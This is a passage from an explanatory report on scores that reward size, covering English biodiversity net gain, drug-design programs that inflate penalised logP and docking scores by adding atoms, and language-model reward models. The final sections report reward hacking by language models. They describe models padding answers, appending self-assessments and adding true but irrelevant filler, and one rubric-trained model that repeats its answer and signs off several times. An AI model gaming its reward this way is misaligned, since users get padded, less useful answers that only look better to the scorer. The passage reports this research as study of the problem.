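To see how much such judgements vary, zu Ermgassen and colleagues gave seven grassland experts the published survey information on 13 patches, without the original scores. The experts agreed with the original assessor on grassland type 42% of the time, on condition 64% of the time, and on both 31% of the time. The sample was very small. The experts also worked from reports instead of visiting the sites, so some of the disagreement may reflect a lack of detail in the reports, but a council officer has to check the developer's figures from the same reports.

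*Improving the ecological outcomes of compensatory conservation by addressing governance gaps* (2023) examined major developments in six early-adopter councils from 2020 to 2022. It found that developers had made a simple recurring error in 21% of applications, and that councils had approved half of those. It also estimated that 27% of all units were at high risk of never being delivered, because they depended on better-condition habitats within the development site that nobody was likely to monitor.

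Defra has closed some of the easier ways to inflate a score. If an owner clears a site before the survey, the assessor may have to use the habitat that was there before and assume it was in good condition unless evidence shows otherwise. Developers can't claim a wildflower meadow in a private garden, because the householder could pave it over. They also have to show that the target condition is achievable, but this check relies on someone at the council who can recognise an unrealistic forecast.

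### Enforcement and delivery

In the 2021 study, developers planned to provide 95% of the units on land they owned or managed. Most of the proposed safeguards applied to the small share they would buy from other landowners. Councils generally act only when somebody reports a breach, and government advice told them to act only if the breach seriously harmed local amenity. A meadow in moderate rather than good condition would be unlikely to count as serious harm, even if a resident noticed the difference.

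The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reached a similar conclusion in *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024), soon after the national rule began. It doubted that local authorities could ensure compliance, and found that Defra still had a long way to go before it could be confident that developers would deliver the benefits.

A survey of new housing found that 39% of the trees in the planting plans were missing or dead and 48% of the native hedges were missing, according to Straitgate Action Group's *Developers routinely ignore nature commitments* (2025). The group is a local campaign, and its summary doesn't indicate that the sites were subject to the 10% rule, so these figures show how builders treated earlier promises. The summary also reports that 80% of planning enforcement officers thought they had too few staff.

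The first count under the national rule found about 13% of the area the government had forecast. Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of conservation groups, searched the official register and sent information requests to councils. It found 609 hectares set aside away from developments and 93 hectares on the development sites, The Independent reported. The government had forecast 5,428 hectares a year (Ames, 2025).

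The figure for development sites is surprisingly low, since developers in the earlier study had planned to put nearly all their units there. Poor records may explain part of the gap, because the official register covers only land away from the development site, and the on-site figures depend on what councils could report. Planning permission also comes months or years before planting, so a low count in the first year could mean either that the policy was failing or that it had barely started.

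Two years later, the rule's effects were still difficult to assess because developers had completed few projects under it, according to the *Biodiversity Net Gain Evaluation Report* (2026) by Natural England, the government's conservation adviser. IES's *BNG in practice* (2025) warns that monitoring might not happen at all, especially on development sites, and calls for a dedicated regulator. Nobody can yet compare promised habitat conditions with actual ones across a large sample.

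### The case for a common unit

Natural England's evaluation is favourable overall. The people it consulted saw the rule as an advance in preserving habitats and compensating for their loss. The rule had already led developers to consider ecology earlier and in a more standard way.

A common unit also means that builders have to provide more habitat if they choose a more valuable site. Suppose a builder can use either 5 hectares of low-distinctiveness arable land, worth 10 units, or 5 hectares of high-distinctiveness grassland in moderate condition, worth 60. The first would require 11 units and the second 66, most of which would have to be the same scarce type of grassland. Housebuilders told researchers that the rule was encouraging them to choose less damaging sites, according to Wildlife and Countryside Link. This may be the metric's most reliable benefit, because the value of a meadow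 that nobody builds on doesn't depend on a forecast. But the evidence comes from builders' own accounts, and they have a reason to describe their choices favourably.

A fixed formula also leaves less room for bargaining. In England's earlier trials, developers could argue for cheaper compensation. They can still argue about whether a field is in poor or moderate condition, but anyone can see how that rating changes the total. Under the older practice, a council might have accepted a row of trees in place of a lost pond without either side writing down what it thought each was worth.

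### Exemptions by area

From 6 August 2026, the government exempted developments of up to 0.2 hectares from the rule unless they harm a priority habitat on the site (Thomson Snell & Passmore, *BNG Update*, 2026). The government's own Regulatory Policy Committee called the impact assessment behind the changes unfit for purpose, partly because it didn't explain why the balance between business and the environment had shifted.

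The government expected the new threshold to exempt about half of the residential permissions that would otherwise have had to comply, according to Mondaq's *Government Proposes Targeted Biodiversity Net Gain Reforms*. It expected the number of existing habitat units requiring compensation to fall by only about 12%, because the exempt sites are small. The change therefore looks about four times as large when measured in permissions as it does in units.

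However, the threshold gives developers a reason to split sites. A developer would owe units for a 0.6-hectare plot submitted as one application, but might owe none if it were split into three, unless the planning authority treated them as a single development. The separate exemption for temporary buildings guards against a similar trick by counting successive permissions for the same development together towards its five-year limit.

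Large infrastructure projects have had to comply with the rule since 2 November. Later that month the Chancellor announced an exemption for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares, although the government had yet to say when it would begin, according to The Legal 500's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Scrub and flowers can grow over an abandoned works, so previously developed land isn't always poor habitat, but a developer who clears an exempt site owes no units for them.

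## Drug-design algorithms that add atoms to raise a score

Chemists looking for new drugs score molecules that nobody has made, because making and testing one can take days or longer. One program proposes molecules, a second scores them, and the first uses the scores to decide what to propose next. Some widely used scores rise with the number of atoms in a molecule, so a program that searches for the highest score may keep adding atoms, even when they make the molecule useless as a drug.

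### Why a preference for oil adds up over atoms

LogP measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in oil than in water. To find it, a chemist shakes the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and lets the two liquids separate. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the substance's concentration in the octanol to its concentration in the water, so a logP of 3 means the concentration is 1,000 times as high in the octanol. A drug usually has to dissolve in blood and pass through the fatty membranes of cells, so drug designers tend to want a moderate logP.

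A gram and a kilogram of the same substance have the same logP, so logP is an intensive measure. But it behaves much like an extensive one when a chemist adds atoms to the molecule. Each extra CH₂ group (a carbon atom with two hydrogens) in a chain multiplies the preference for octanol by roughly the same factor, and so adds roughly the same amount to logP.

Software can estimate logP by giving each atom a value based on its element and neighbours, then adding up the values. In RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, each extra CH₂ group in a chain adds about 0.39. Ten of them add 3.9, which multiplies the estimated ratio of the compound's concentration in octanol to that in water by about 8,000.

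Researchers have often compared molecule-design programs by their scores on penalised logP:

penalised logP = logP − synthesis score − penalty for large rings

The synthesis score estimates how hard a molecule is to make, from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). The two penalties discourage some strange molecules, but a straight carbon chain mostly avoids them because it has no rings and a fairly simple structure. The synthesis score also can't exceed 10, while logP has no upper limit, so a long enough chain's logP can outweigh the penalty.

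### Carbon chains and sulphur chains

Zhou, Kearnes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called MolDQN to build molecules in steps, at each of which it could add an atom, change a bond or leave the molecule alone. When they rewarded it for penalised logP and gave it 38 steps, starting from nothing, it produced molecules that were "obviously not drug-like". They describe the policy it learned as "adding carbon atoms wherever possible".

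They also tested two much simpler methods, one that made random changes and one that always made whichever change raised the score most at that step. The table gives each method's best score on penalised logP and on QED, a measure of drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

| Method | Penalised logP | QED |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | −3.99 | 0.64 |
| Best immediate change | 11.41 | 0.39 |
| MolDQN | 11.84 | 0.948 |

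Choosing the best immediate change at each step worked almost as well as MolDQN for penalised logP but very badly for QED. A program can maximise a sum such as penalised logP by adding the most valuable piece each time, without planning ahead, much as the optimiser with a fixed budget could spend all its money on the same filler. QED depends on a balance between properties, so a change that raises it now may limit later improvements.

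Zhou and colleagues found that the penalised logP of plain carbon chains rose almost linearly with the number of atoms. A program could therefore score higher just because its designers allowed larger molecules. To compare fairly with an earlier program, Zhou and colleagues had to use the same limit of 38 steps. They called logP a "broken" metric and recommended using it only as a sanity check.

Additional penalties don't necessarily help. In *GraphDF*, Luo, Yan and Ji (2021) trained a design program with a reward that penalized badly strained structures and certain chemical groups. A straight carbon chain has no strained rings or unusual groups, so these penalties do little to stop a program from lengthening it.

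Sulphur is a better filler than carbon. Thiede, Krenn and colleagues (2020), in *Curiosity in exploring chemical space*, name a chain of sulphur atoms as the best known solution for penalised logP, crediting earlier research. This is probably because RDKit's formula adds about 0.65 for each sulphur atom in a chain, compared with 0.39 for a CH₂ group. When the number of atoms is limited, a program can score higher by using the element that adds the most per atom.

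The programs that Thiede and colleagues trained kept getting stuck on carbon chains. Even after the researchers supplied a sulphur atom as the starting point, only two programs found the sulphur chain. To encourage exploration, both received an extra "curiosity" reward for proposing molecules whose scores they had predicted badly. The average best score rose from 9.58 without this reward to 10.36 with it.

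The curious programs scored better on the measure in use, but they had arguably got worse at designing drugs, because long sulphur chains tend to break up into rings of eight atoms. Thiede and colleagues did not screen for stability, and they say that a trained chemist may find some of the structures odd.

### A limit of 60 atoms

The obvious correction is to limit the size of the molecule. Muthyala, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TRACE*, allowing at most 60 heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen). They compared their program, also called TRACE, with several others. TRACE makes small changes to a promising molecule and uses a statistical model to choose which of the results to score. LOL-BO, which came closest to TRACE on penalised logP, searches an abstract space where a neural network has given each molecule a position. Each program could score 1,000 molecules per run, and the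 researchers averaged the results of five runs.

| | TRACE | LOL-BO |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms in the best molecule | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Best penalised logP | 14.84 | 18.23 |
| Rank correlation between score and size | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Both programs used almost all of the size allowance. The correlations in the last row cover every molecule that each program scored, so they indicate that larger molecules tended to score better throughout the search.

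The limit stopped the molecules from growing, but the programs could still choose atoms that score well. LOL-BO used slightly fewer atoms than TRACE but scored 3.4 points more, averaging about 0.31 points per atom compared with 0.25. Its best molecules contained long, water-repelling chains and, in some runs, unusual groups rich in phosphorus. Similarly, the paperclip factory that could bend only a fixed number of clips had reason to switch from steel to lead, which is denser.

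Penalised logP would probably have been a poor guide for choosing between these programs. On six other tasks, which included resembling particular known drugs and matching a predicted biological activity, TRACE had the best average rank of seven methods (1.73) and LOL-BO the worst (5.93). The comparison may be unfair to LOL-BO, because Muthyala and colleagues kept its neural network fixed during the search, whereas the full method updates it. They reported penalised logP separately from their main results, to see how a program behaves when a score is easy to exploit.

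Zhou and colleagues suggested another correction, aiming for a range instead of a maximum. They gave MolDQN a reward of 1 for any molecule inside the range and subtracted more points the further a molecule fell outside it. The program met the target every time, both for a logP of 5 to 5.5 and for a molecular weight of 500 to 550.

Once a molecule is in the target range, extra atoms don't raise its score, and adding too many lowers it. But the chemist has to know which range to set, and every molecule inside it gets the same reward. MolDQN also produced only one to three different molecules for each target, which gives a chemist little to choose from.

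### Docking scores

Many drugs work by occupying a pocket on the surface of a protein. A docking program predicts how well a molecule would do this. It places a three-dimensional model of the molecule in the pocket, tries many positions and shapes, and estimates the strength of the attraction in each.

Much of that estimate is a sum over contacts. Each pair of nearby atoms, one in the molecule and one in the protein, adds a little attraction, or some repulsion if they are too close. An extra atom that touches the protein without colliding with it therefore usually improves the score. Unlike logP, the total can't rise forever, because once the molecule fills the pocket, new atoms run into the protein or stick out into the surrounding water.

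Eisenhuth, Liessmann and colleagues (2024) saw this preference for size while developing REvoLd, a program that imitates evolution to search a catalogue of more than 20 billion molecules that a supplier can make to order by joining standard fragments. REvoLd starts with 200 random molecules and docks each one 150 times, keeping the best result. It then swaps fragments between promising molecules or replaces some fragments with others, docks the new molecules, and carries up to 50 into the next generation. A full search lasts 30 generations.

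In the first runs, the molecules grew larger with every generation. Larger molecules can make more contacts, but the researchers point out that the resulting docking scores don't match laboratory results. This problem differed from the sulphur chains because all the molecules came from a catalogue of compounds a supplier can make, yet their size could still inflate their scores.

### Dividing by a root of the atom count

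Medicinal chemists already had a correction for size, ligand efficiency, which is the binding energy divided by the number of heavy atoms. (A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein.) Eisenhuth and colleagues tested this along with three weaker versions:

fitness = energy / ⁿ√(heavy atoms), for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4

This is ordinary ligand efficiency when n = 1. The program divides by the square root of the atom count when n = 2, the cube root when n = 3, and the fourth root when n = 4. Stronger binding has a more negative energy, so the lowest fitness is best. The following figures for three imaginary molecules show how much the choice of n matters.

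| Heavy atoms | Energy | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −12 | −0.75 | −3.00 | −4.76 | −6.00 |
| 25 | −16 | −0.64 | −3.20 | −5.47 | −7.16 |
| 49 | −21 | −0.43 | −3.00 | −5.74 | −7.94 |

The largest of the three molecules has the best uncorrected energy, and it still ranks first when the energy is divided by the fourth root or cube root of the atom count. Dividing by the square root puts the middle-sized molecule first, and ordinary ligand efficiency, which divides by the full atom count, puts the smallest first.

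The root n determines how much more strongly a larger molecule must bind to keep the same fitness. If a molecule doubles its number of atoms, its energy must improve by 100% with n = 1, 41% with n = 2, 26% with n = 3 and 19% with n = 4. If the energy grows in proportion to the atom count raised to the power a, adding atoms still raises the fitness whenever a is greater than 1/n. Pockets differ in shape and size, so a root that cancels the advantage of size for one protein may correct too little or too much for another.

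To choose a root, Eisenhuth and colleagues docked molecules known to bind to four proteins. Without a correction, the larger molecules scored better. Ordinary ligand efficiency instead strongly favoured fragment-sized molecules, which are usually too small to bind a protein tightly.

The cube root and fourth root came closest to removing the relationship between size and score, but the researchers chose the square root. With the higher roots, the advantage of size sometimes returned, as with the orexin receptor. The fourth root also gave the same top-scoring molecule as no correction for all four proteins, and the cube root did so for three.

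They also considered a slight bias against large molecules useful during a search. This seems sensible, because a correction that is right on average for a fixed set of molecules may be too weak for a program that looks for exceptions. The square-root score is the geometric mean of the plain energy and the ligand efficiency, so a molecule needs reasonable values of both to score well.

With this correction, REvoLd found high-scoring molecules 869 to 1,622 times as often as random selection did, depending on the protein. These figures show that REvoLd searches well, but not that the molecules would bind. The researchers counted a molecule as a hit if its corrected score passed a threshold, and they had not yet tested any of the molecules in a laboratory.

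For one protein, ABL1, REvoLd found 99 molecules that scored better than the best known binder, while a random sample of 100,000 contained none. Some of the 99 may be excellent drugs, but others may score well because the docking program overrates some feature of their structure. Dividing the score by a root of the atom count doesn't help tell them apart. Eisenhuth and colleagues say future experiments need to test how prone REvoLd is to exploiting such errors.

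### Drug-likeness as a multiplier or a minimum

Thiede and colleagues explain that the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED) compares eight properties of a molecule with those of 771 approved oral drugs. Molecular weight and logP are among the eight, so a molecule that grows well beyond the normal size for a drug loses points.

On its own, QED is a poor guide to which molecule to make. It does not take any particular protein into account, so a molecule can score very well without treating any disease. It is also easy to push close to its maximum. MolDQN and an earlier program both reached 0.948, so the score does little to distinguish good programs.

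QED is more useful in combination with docking. Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *PMO-Dock*, compared four design programs on tasks that use both. One of the programs, Saturn, learned to find binders from a reward that multiplies three terms:

(docking score/20) × QED × (10 − synthesis score)/9

Here the docking score is positive, and higher is better. A molecule with a docking score of 10, a QED of 0.8 and a synthesis score of 3 gets a reward of 0.31. If extra atoms raise the docking score to 12 but lower QED to 0.6, the reward falls to 0.28. If they raise the docking score to 14 for the same loss of QED, the reward rises to 0.33. Multiplying the scores therefore penalizes added atoms that lower QED, but a program can still increase the reward by trading drug-likeness for contacts if the docking score rises enough.

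Setting a minimum for QED, a measure of drug-likeness, only limits how much drug-likeness a program can trade for better docking. If the minimum is 0.5, the program can let a molecule's QED fall from 0.8 to 0.5 without penalty. The properties in QED are also mostly totals, such as weight or the number of rotatable bonds, and give little information about how the parts of a molecule fit together.

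### Subtracting the score for another protein

A greasy chain tends to stick to many proteins, which is one reason bulky molecules can cause side effects. A designer can therefore reward the difference between a molecule's docking score on the intended protein and its score on a protein it should avoid. If a longer chain raises the first score from 10 to 12 and the second from 7 to 9, the difference stays at 3, so the chain doesn't increase the reward.

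DOCKSTRING, a set of docking tasks released in 2021, includes a selectivity task. The molecule has to bind to JAK2, an enzyme involved in the immune system, and avoid LCK, another enzyme of the same broad family. Simonyan and colleagues believed that their benchmark, released about five years later, was the first with a selectivity task. It has five, and in each the molecule should bind to one pocket of the enzyme TYK2 and avoid either TYK2's other pocket or a pocket in a related enzyme.

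Ranking molecules only by the difference between their docking scores on the two pockets can reward weak binding. A molecule that scores 6 on the intended pocket and 1 on the other has a gap of 5, so it ranks above one that scores 12 and 9, which has a gap of 3. Simonyan and colleagues therefore also require a docking score of at least 10.67 on the intended pocket, which is the score of deucravacitinib, an approved psoriasis drug that binds there.

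Subtraction still rewards atoms that fit in one pocket and collide with the wall of the other. A chemist may want that, since shape is one reason real drugs bind to one protein and not to a similar one. But subtraction also rewards mistakes in docking the second protein. The docking program searches partly at random and sometimes misses a good fit in the pocket that the molecule should avoid, which makes the molecule look more selective than it is. A program that tries 3,000 molecules will probably come across some of these errors.

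To reduce the risk, Simonyan and colleagues docked each molecule three times in these tasks and searched more thoroughly each time. In a small trial, three runs gave steadier results than one run at twice the search effort. Repeating the docking makes lucky errors rarer but doesn't correct an error that occurs on every run.

Muthyala and colleagues used a similar subtraction to design a catalyst molecule that would not lose the iron atom at its center. They calculated the energy of each molecule with and without its iron. Adding an atom at the edge changes both energies, but much of the change cancels out, so the difference mostly reflects how firmly the molecule holds the iron.

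After 80 candidates, the energy needed to remove the iron had risen from 0.42 to 2.59 electronvolts. The researchers ran only one such search and did not report how the result varied with size, so it's unclear how completely the subtraction removed any advantage larger molecules had.

### Molecules that look reasonable

The strongest evidence that these corrections work together is a manual inspection by Simonyan and colleagues, who looked at molecules from all four programs and found no unrealistic parts or chemically implausible patterns. These molecules are much more realistic than the carbon and sulphur chains, and the conditions in the 25 tasks help explain the improvement.

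| Tasks | Minimum QED | Maximum synthesis score | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding binders (5) | 0.5 | 5 | Docking score of at least 8.5 to 10.3, depending on the protein | Share of 3,000 molecules that qualify |
| Improving a known molecule (15) | 0.6 | 4 | Minimum docking score, and similarity of at least 0.6 to the starting molecule | Best docking score among 1,000 molecules |
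| Binding selectively (5) | 0.4 | 4 | Docking score of at least 10.67 on the intended pocket | Largest gap among 3,000 molecules |

None of the tasks limits the number of atoms, but the minimum QED rules out a 38-carbon chain, and the similarity condition keeps an improved molecule fairly close to its starting point. In the tasks on finding binders, a molecule gets no extra credit for exceeding the docking threshold, so adding atoms after that doesn't raise the final measure. That measure counts molecules, and two that differ by a single atom count separately. A program can therefore do well with many variations on one good design, although Saturn, which did best on these tasks, has a filter to discourage this.

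Inspection is good at finding strange structures, but a molecule can look normal and still have an inflated docking score. Simonyan and colleagues don't say how many molecules they inspected. In a separate test, they checked the docked positions of 1,335 of the highest-scoring molecules with PoseBusters, software that detects physical errors such as distorted bonds or atoms that overlap the protein. Only 55.7% passed every check. A docking score for a physically impossible position is not good evidence that the molecule would bind.

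Docking causes some of these failures. When the researchers applied the same procedure to 308 ligands from PoseBusters' own benchmark, 77.3% passed, so nearly a quarter failed even though no design program had searched for a high score. The pass rate for the designed molecules was still more than 20 percentage points lower. It was lowest for the selectivity tasks, at 42.9%, even though subtraction should cancel much of the advantage of bulk.

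The programs with the largest gaps in selectivity also had the lowest pass rates. The gaps in this table are averages over the three selectivity tasks that the researchers held back for the final test, and the pass rates cover high-scoring molecules from all three kinds of task.

| Program | Average selectivity gap | Passed every PoseBusters check |
|---|---|---|
| ChemLlama | 4.41 | 50.8% |
| Saturn | 3.37 | 55.0% |
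| GenMol | 2.64 | 57.7% |
| Genetic-guided GFN | 2.05 | 60.6% |

This result is consistent with the better searchers finding more errors in the docking program, but with only four programs, the exact reversal could be a coincidence.

Simonyan and colleagues also rescored molecules from the other two kinds of task with AutoDock Vina, an established docking program. For most groups of molecules, the scores agreed closely with those from QuickVina, the program they had used in the search. They concluded that the design programs were not just exploiting peculiarities of QuickVina. But QuickVina is a faster version of AutoDock Vina and estimates binding in essentially the same way, so the two would share any tendency to overrate large molecules. Comparing docking scores with atom counts, as Muthyala and colleagues did for penalised logP, would test for this more directly, but Simonyan and colleagues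 don't report such a comparison.

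## Long answers from language models, and rewards that count correct or required content

Developers train language models by scoring their answers. These scores are supposed to measure quality, but some tend to rise with each added sentence, much as docking scores rise with each added atom. This can happen because people often gave the longer answers higher ratings in the examples they rated. Researchers have tried to remove the effect of length from the score, and also to replace the score with a count of true or required statements.

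### How length gets into the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, people start by comparing pairs of answers and marking the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number. The language model then writes answers to many practice questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm maximises

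average score − k × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved during training, and k sets the penalty for moving.

Longer answers tend to get higher ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find complex answers hard to judge and treat length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model has to combine accuracy, relevance, conciseness and all other qualities into one number, and length is much easier to detect than conciseness. The survey also summarises earlier research by Singhal and others, which found that answers grew steadily longer during training as models added repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Length alone explained a large part of the apparent improvement.

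The raters weren't necessarily wrong to favor longer answers. A complicated question often needs a long answer, so length may have been a fair guide to quality among answers that hadn't been optimized for a reward model's score. Similarly, nitrogen was a fair guide to the protein in milk until sellers added melamine.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (*Writing-Zero*, 2025) measured one kind of filler. They trained a model on creative writing in Chinese, using an ordinary reward model that gives each text a single score. The trained model often followed its story or essay with a long explanation of how well it had met the request. These explanations made up 22% of the average response.

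The researchers also trained the same starting model with a reward model that compares two texts, writes a critique and gives each a score out of 10. A text earned +1 if it beat another text the model had just written for the same request, and −1 if it didn't. With this method, explanations made up less than 5% of the average response. Responses from the model trained on single scores were 45% longer, and the extra explanations accounted for about three fifths of the difference.

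The pairwise reward model was worse than the ordinary one at predicting which of two existing texts people preferred. On a test of cultural and creative writing, it was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary model, which had much more training data. Accuracy on a fixed set of texts is evidently a poor guide to how reliable a score will remain when a model is trained to raise it. But Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the reward model, so the improvement may not come from the comparisons alone.

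The model trained on single scores also got a misleadingly high score on WritingBench, a public writing test. Some of its early responses were gibberish, yet it scored 8.87, compared with 8.29 for the model trained on comparisons. A scoring model that the researchers had built to match human ratings ranked the two in the opposite order, at 2.83 and 3.84.

### Length bias in five reward models

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias, because the longer answers may be better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by using school maths problems, where they could lengthen an answer without changing whether it was right.

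For each problem they collected a wrong answer and a right answer of similar length, averaging 184 and 171 words. A language model then rewrote the right answer with more explanation and context, bringing it to 477 words on average. A reward model without length bias should choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or padded. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model chose the right answer, before and after a correction.

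| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, shows the familiar bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it chooses the right answer 84% of the time when that answer is padded. The four newer models tend to favor shorter answers. When the correct answer is padded, AllenAI's model chooses the wrong one on 44% of problems, up from 19%.

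Developers trained the newer models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Dividing docking scores by the full number of atoms overcorrected in the same way.

The newer models penalise length only on some tests. On RewardBench2, a broad test that includes chat and safety questions, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Some of this preference may be deserved, since nobody controlled for the quality of the answers.

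### Removing the direction that encodes length

The correction in the table doesn't require retraining. A reward model first converts the question and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, along which padded and concise answers differ. They then replaced h with

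h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p, and let the model calculate the score as usual. If length affects the score only through that direction, it no longer has any effect.

The correction narrowed the gap between concise and padded answers for all five models, though only slightly for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 84% to 47%, no better than guessing, so its earlier score had come from their length. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

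To test the effect of selecting for a high score, the researchers generated 64 answers to each of 512 everyday requests and took the one each reward model scored highest. They built a new correction for this test from other requests of the same kind. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score, among answers to the same request, from 0.10 to 0.04. Another language model then compared the answers chosen with and without the correction, adjusting for length. The corrected choices did better for four of the reward models, but won only 46% of the time for AllenAI's.

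An older correction, by Huang and others, shows how measuring length bias across all requests together can mislead. The correction estimates how scores depend on length across all requests and subtracts the effect, which cut the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, however, the correlation averaged 0.12, slightly stronger than with no correction, and four of the five reward models now favoured short answers. A program that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to one request, so the remaining bias would still affect which one it picks.

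Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores. Training searches much more thoroughly than picking from 64 answers does, and might find other ways in which padding raises the score.

### Counting true claims

Developers can reward something they want more of, such as true statements, instead of correcting a score for length. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried this at Meta with an automatic fact-checker called VeriScore. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports the claim. The original version took about two minutes per answer. Training requires thousands of checks, so the researchers ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

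A model rewarded for factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported, can get a perfect score by stating one safe fact and stopping. In a preliminary stage, the researchers generated ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest precision. Precision rose by 11 percentage points, but the number of supported claims per answer fell by a quarter.

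Rewarding the number of supported claims has the opposite problem, because a model can always add more true statements. As an extreme case, Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article, which would be accurate and detailed but useless.

In an early experiment, someone asked a language model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The fact-checker gave the answer high marks for precision and detail. Every claim after the first sentence was filler, though it would have been useful in answering a different question.

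### A reward with three terms

The reward that Chen and colleagues designed is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model acting as judge prefers the answer to a reference answer from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

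The logarithm makes each additional claim add less than the one before. Going from 10 supported claims to 21 adds as much to the detail term as going from 21 to 43, because 1 + F doubles each time. A model can still always raise its score a little by adding another true statement.

True filler also raises the precision term. An answer with 24 supported claims out of 46, about average for the model before training, gets 24/47, or 0.51. If the model keeps the 22 unsupported claims but dilutes them with 20 true statements about immigration law, the answer gets 44/67, or 0.66. Deleting the unsupported claims instead would raise the term to 0.96, but the model would have to identify them first.

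The reward adds its terms, so a failure on one doesn't cancel the others. With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, an irrelevant answer with 50 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.98. An answer that the judge prefers, with 29 supported claims out of 40, scores 0.71 + 0.1, or 0.81. Multiplying the terms would give the irrelevant answer a score of zero, but it would do the same to every other answer that lost the comparison, and the fact-checker would have no influence on how the model improved those answers.

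### What each term did

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with several versions of the reward and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred an answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
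|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

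Without the relevance term, the model with the highest precision and more supported claims had the lowest win rate. The researchers read its answers and found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both figures. They thought it counterintuitive that rewarding detail improved precision. One explanation, based on the arithmetic above, is that safe general statements raise both terms at once.

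Adding the relevance term to precision brought the win rate to 54.4%, with 23% more supported claims than before training. Chen and colleagues present this version as their main result, so their best-known model was trained without a reward for detail.

With ten times the weight on detail, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. The weights help explain the drop. At λ = 0.1, losing the comparison lowers the reward by 0.1, and a model can offset that through the detail term by going from 20 supported claims to about 56. At λ = 0.01, it would have to multiply 1 + F by more than 22,000, so it is very hard to make up for lost relevance with detail alone.

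No people took part in the evaluation. Chen and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that checking a long answer by hand costs about $4. They used a different judge for testing than for training, and the original version of VeriScore instead of their faster one, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of one checker. But the two versions work in the same way and would probably make some of the same mistakes.

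### Checklists and recall

Checking the facts in an answer doesn't show whether it leaves out something important. So for medical questions and others without a single right answer, developers have begun to write a checklist, often called a rubric, for each question. A rubric for a question about a cough might require the answer to name a suitable medicine and say when to see a doctor. Each item has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the items the answer satisfies divided by the total weight.

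A reward that counts required content measures recall, the share of that content that appears in the answer. Repeating a point doesn't raise recall, because each item counts only once. But adding a paragraph doesn't lower it, and the new text might satisfy another item. Few items discourage adding text. In RubricHub, a widely used collection, about 90% of items require something to be present and 9% require something to be absent.

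In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on 12,519 medical questions from this collection. With recall as the reward, the model's coverage of the checklists rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, and its answers became 3.8 times as long. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from the trained and original models without seeing the checklist, it chose the trained model's only 3.1% of the time.

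One user, whose cough had returned in hot, rainy weather, asked whether allergies could cause it. The trained model gave a reasonable answer, wished the user well and signed off as Qwen. It then added a note, signed off again, and started a more detailed version of the same answer, followed by another. It recommended the same three antihistamines in four places.

Filler did more harm in an answer to a physics problem. The model correctly calculated the work done by a force, then added a check in which it wrongly classed the force as one that does no work around a closed path. It dismissed the resulting contradiction and kept its original answer.

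### Precision for required content

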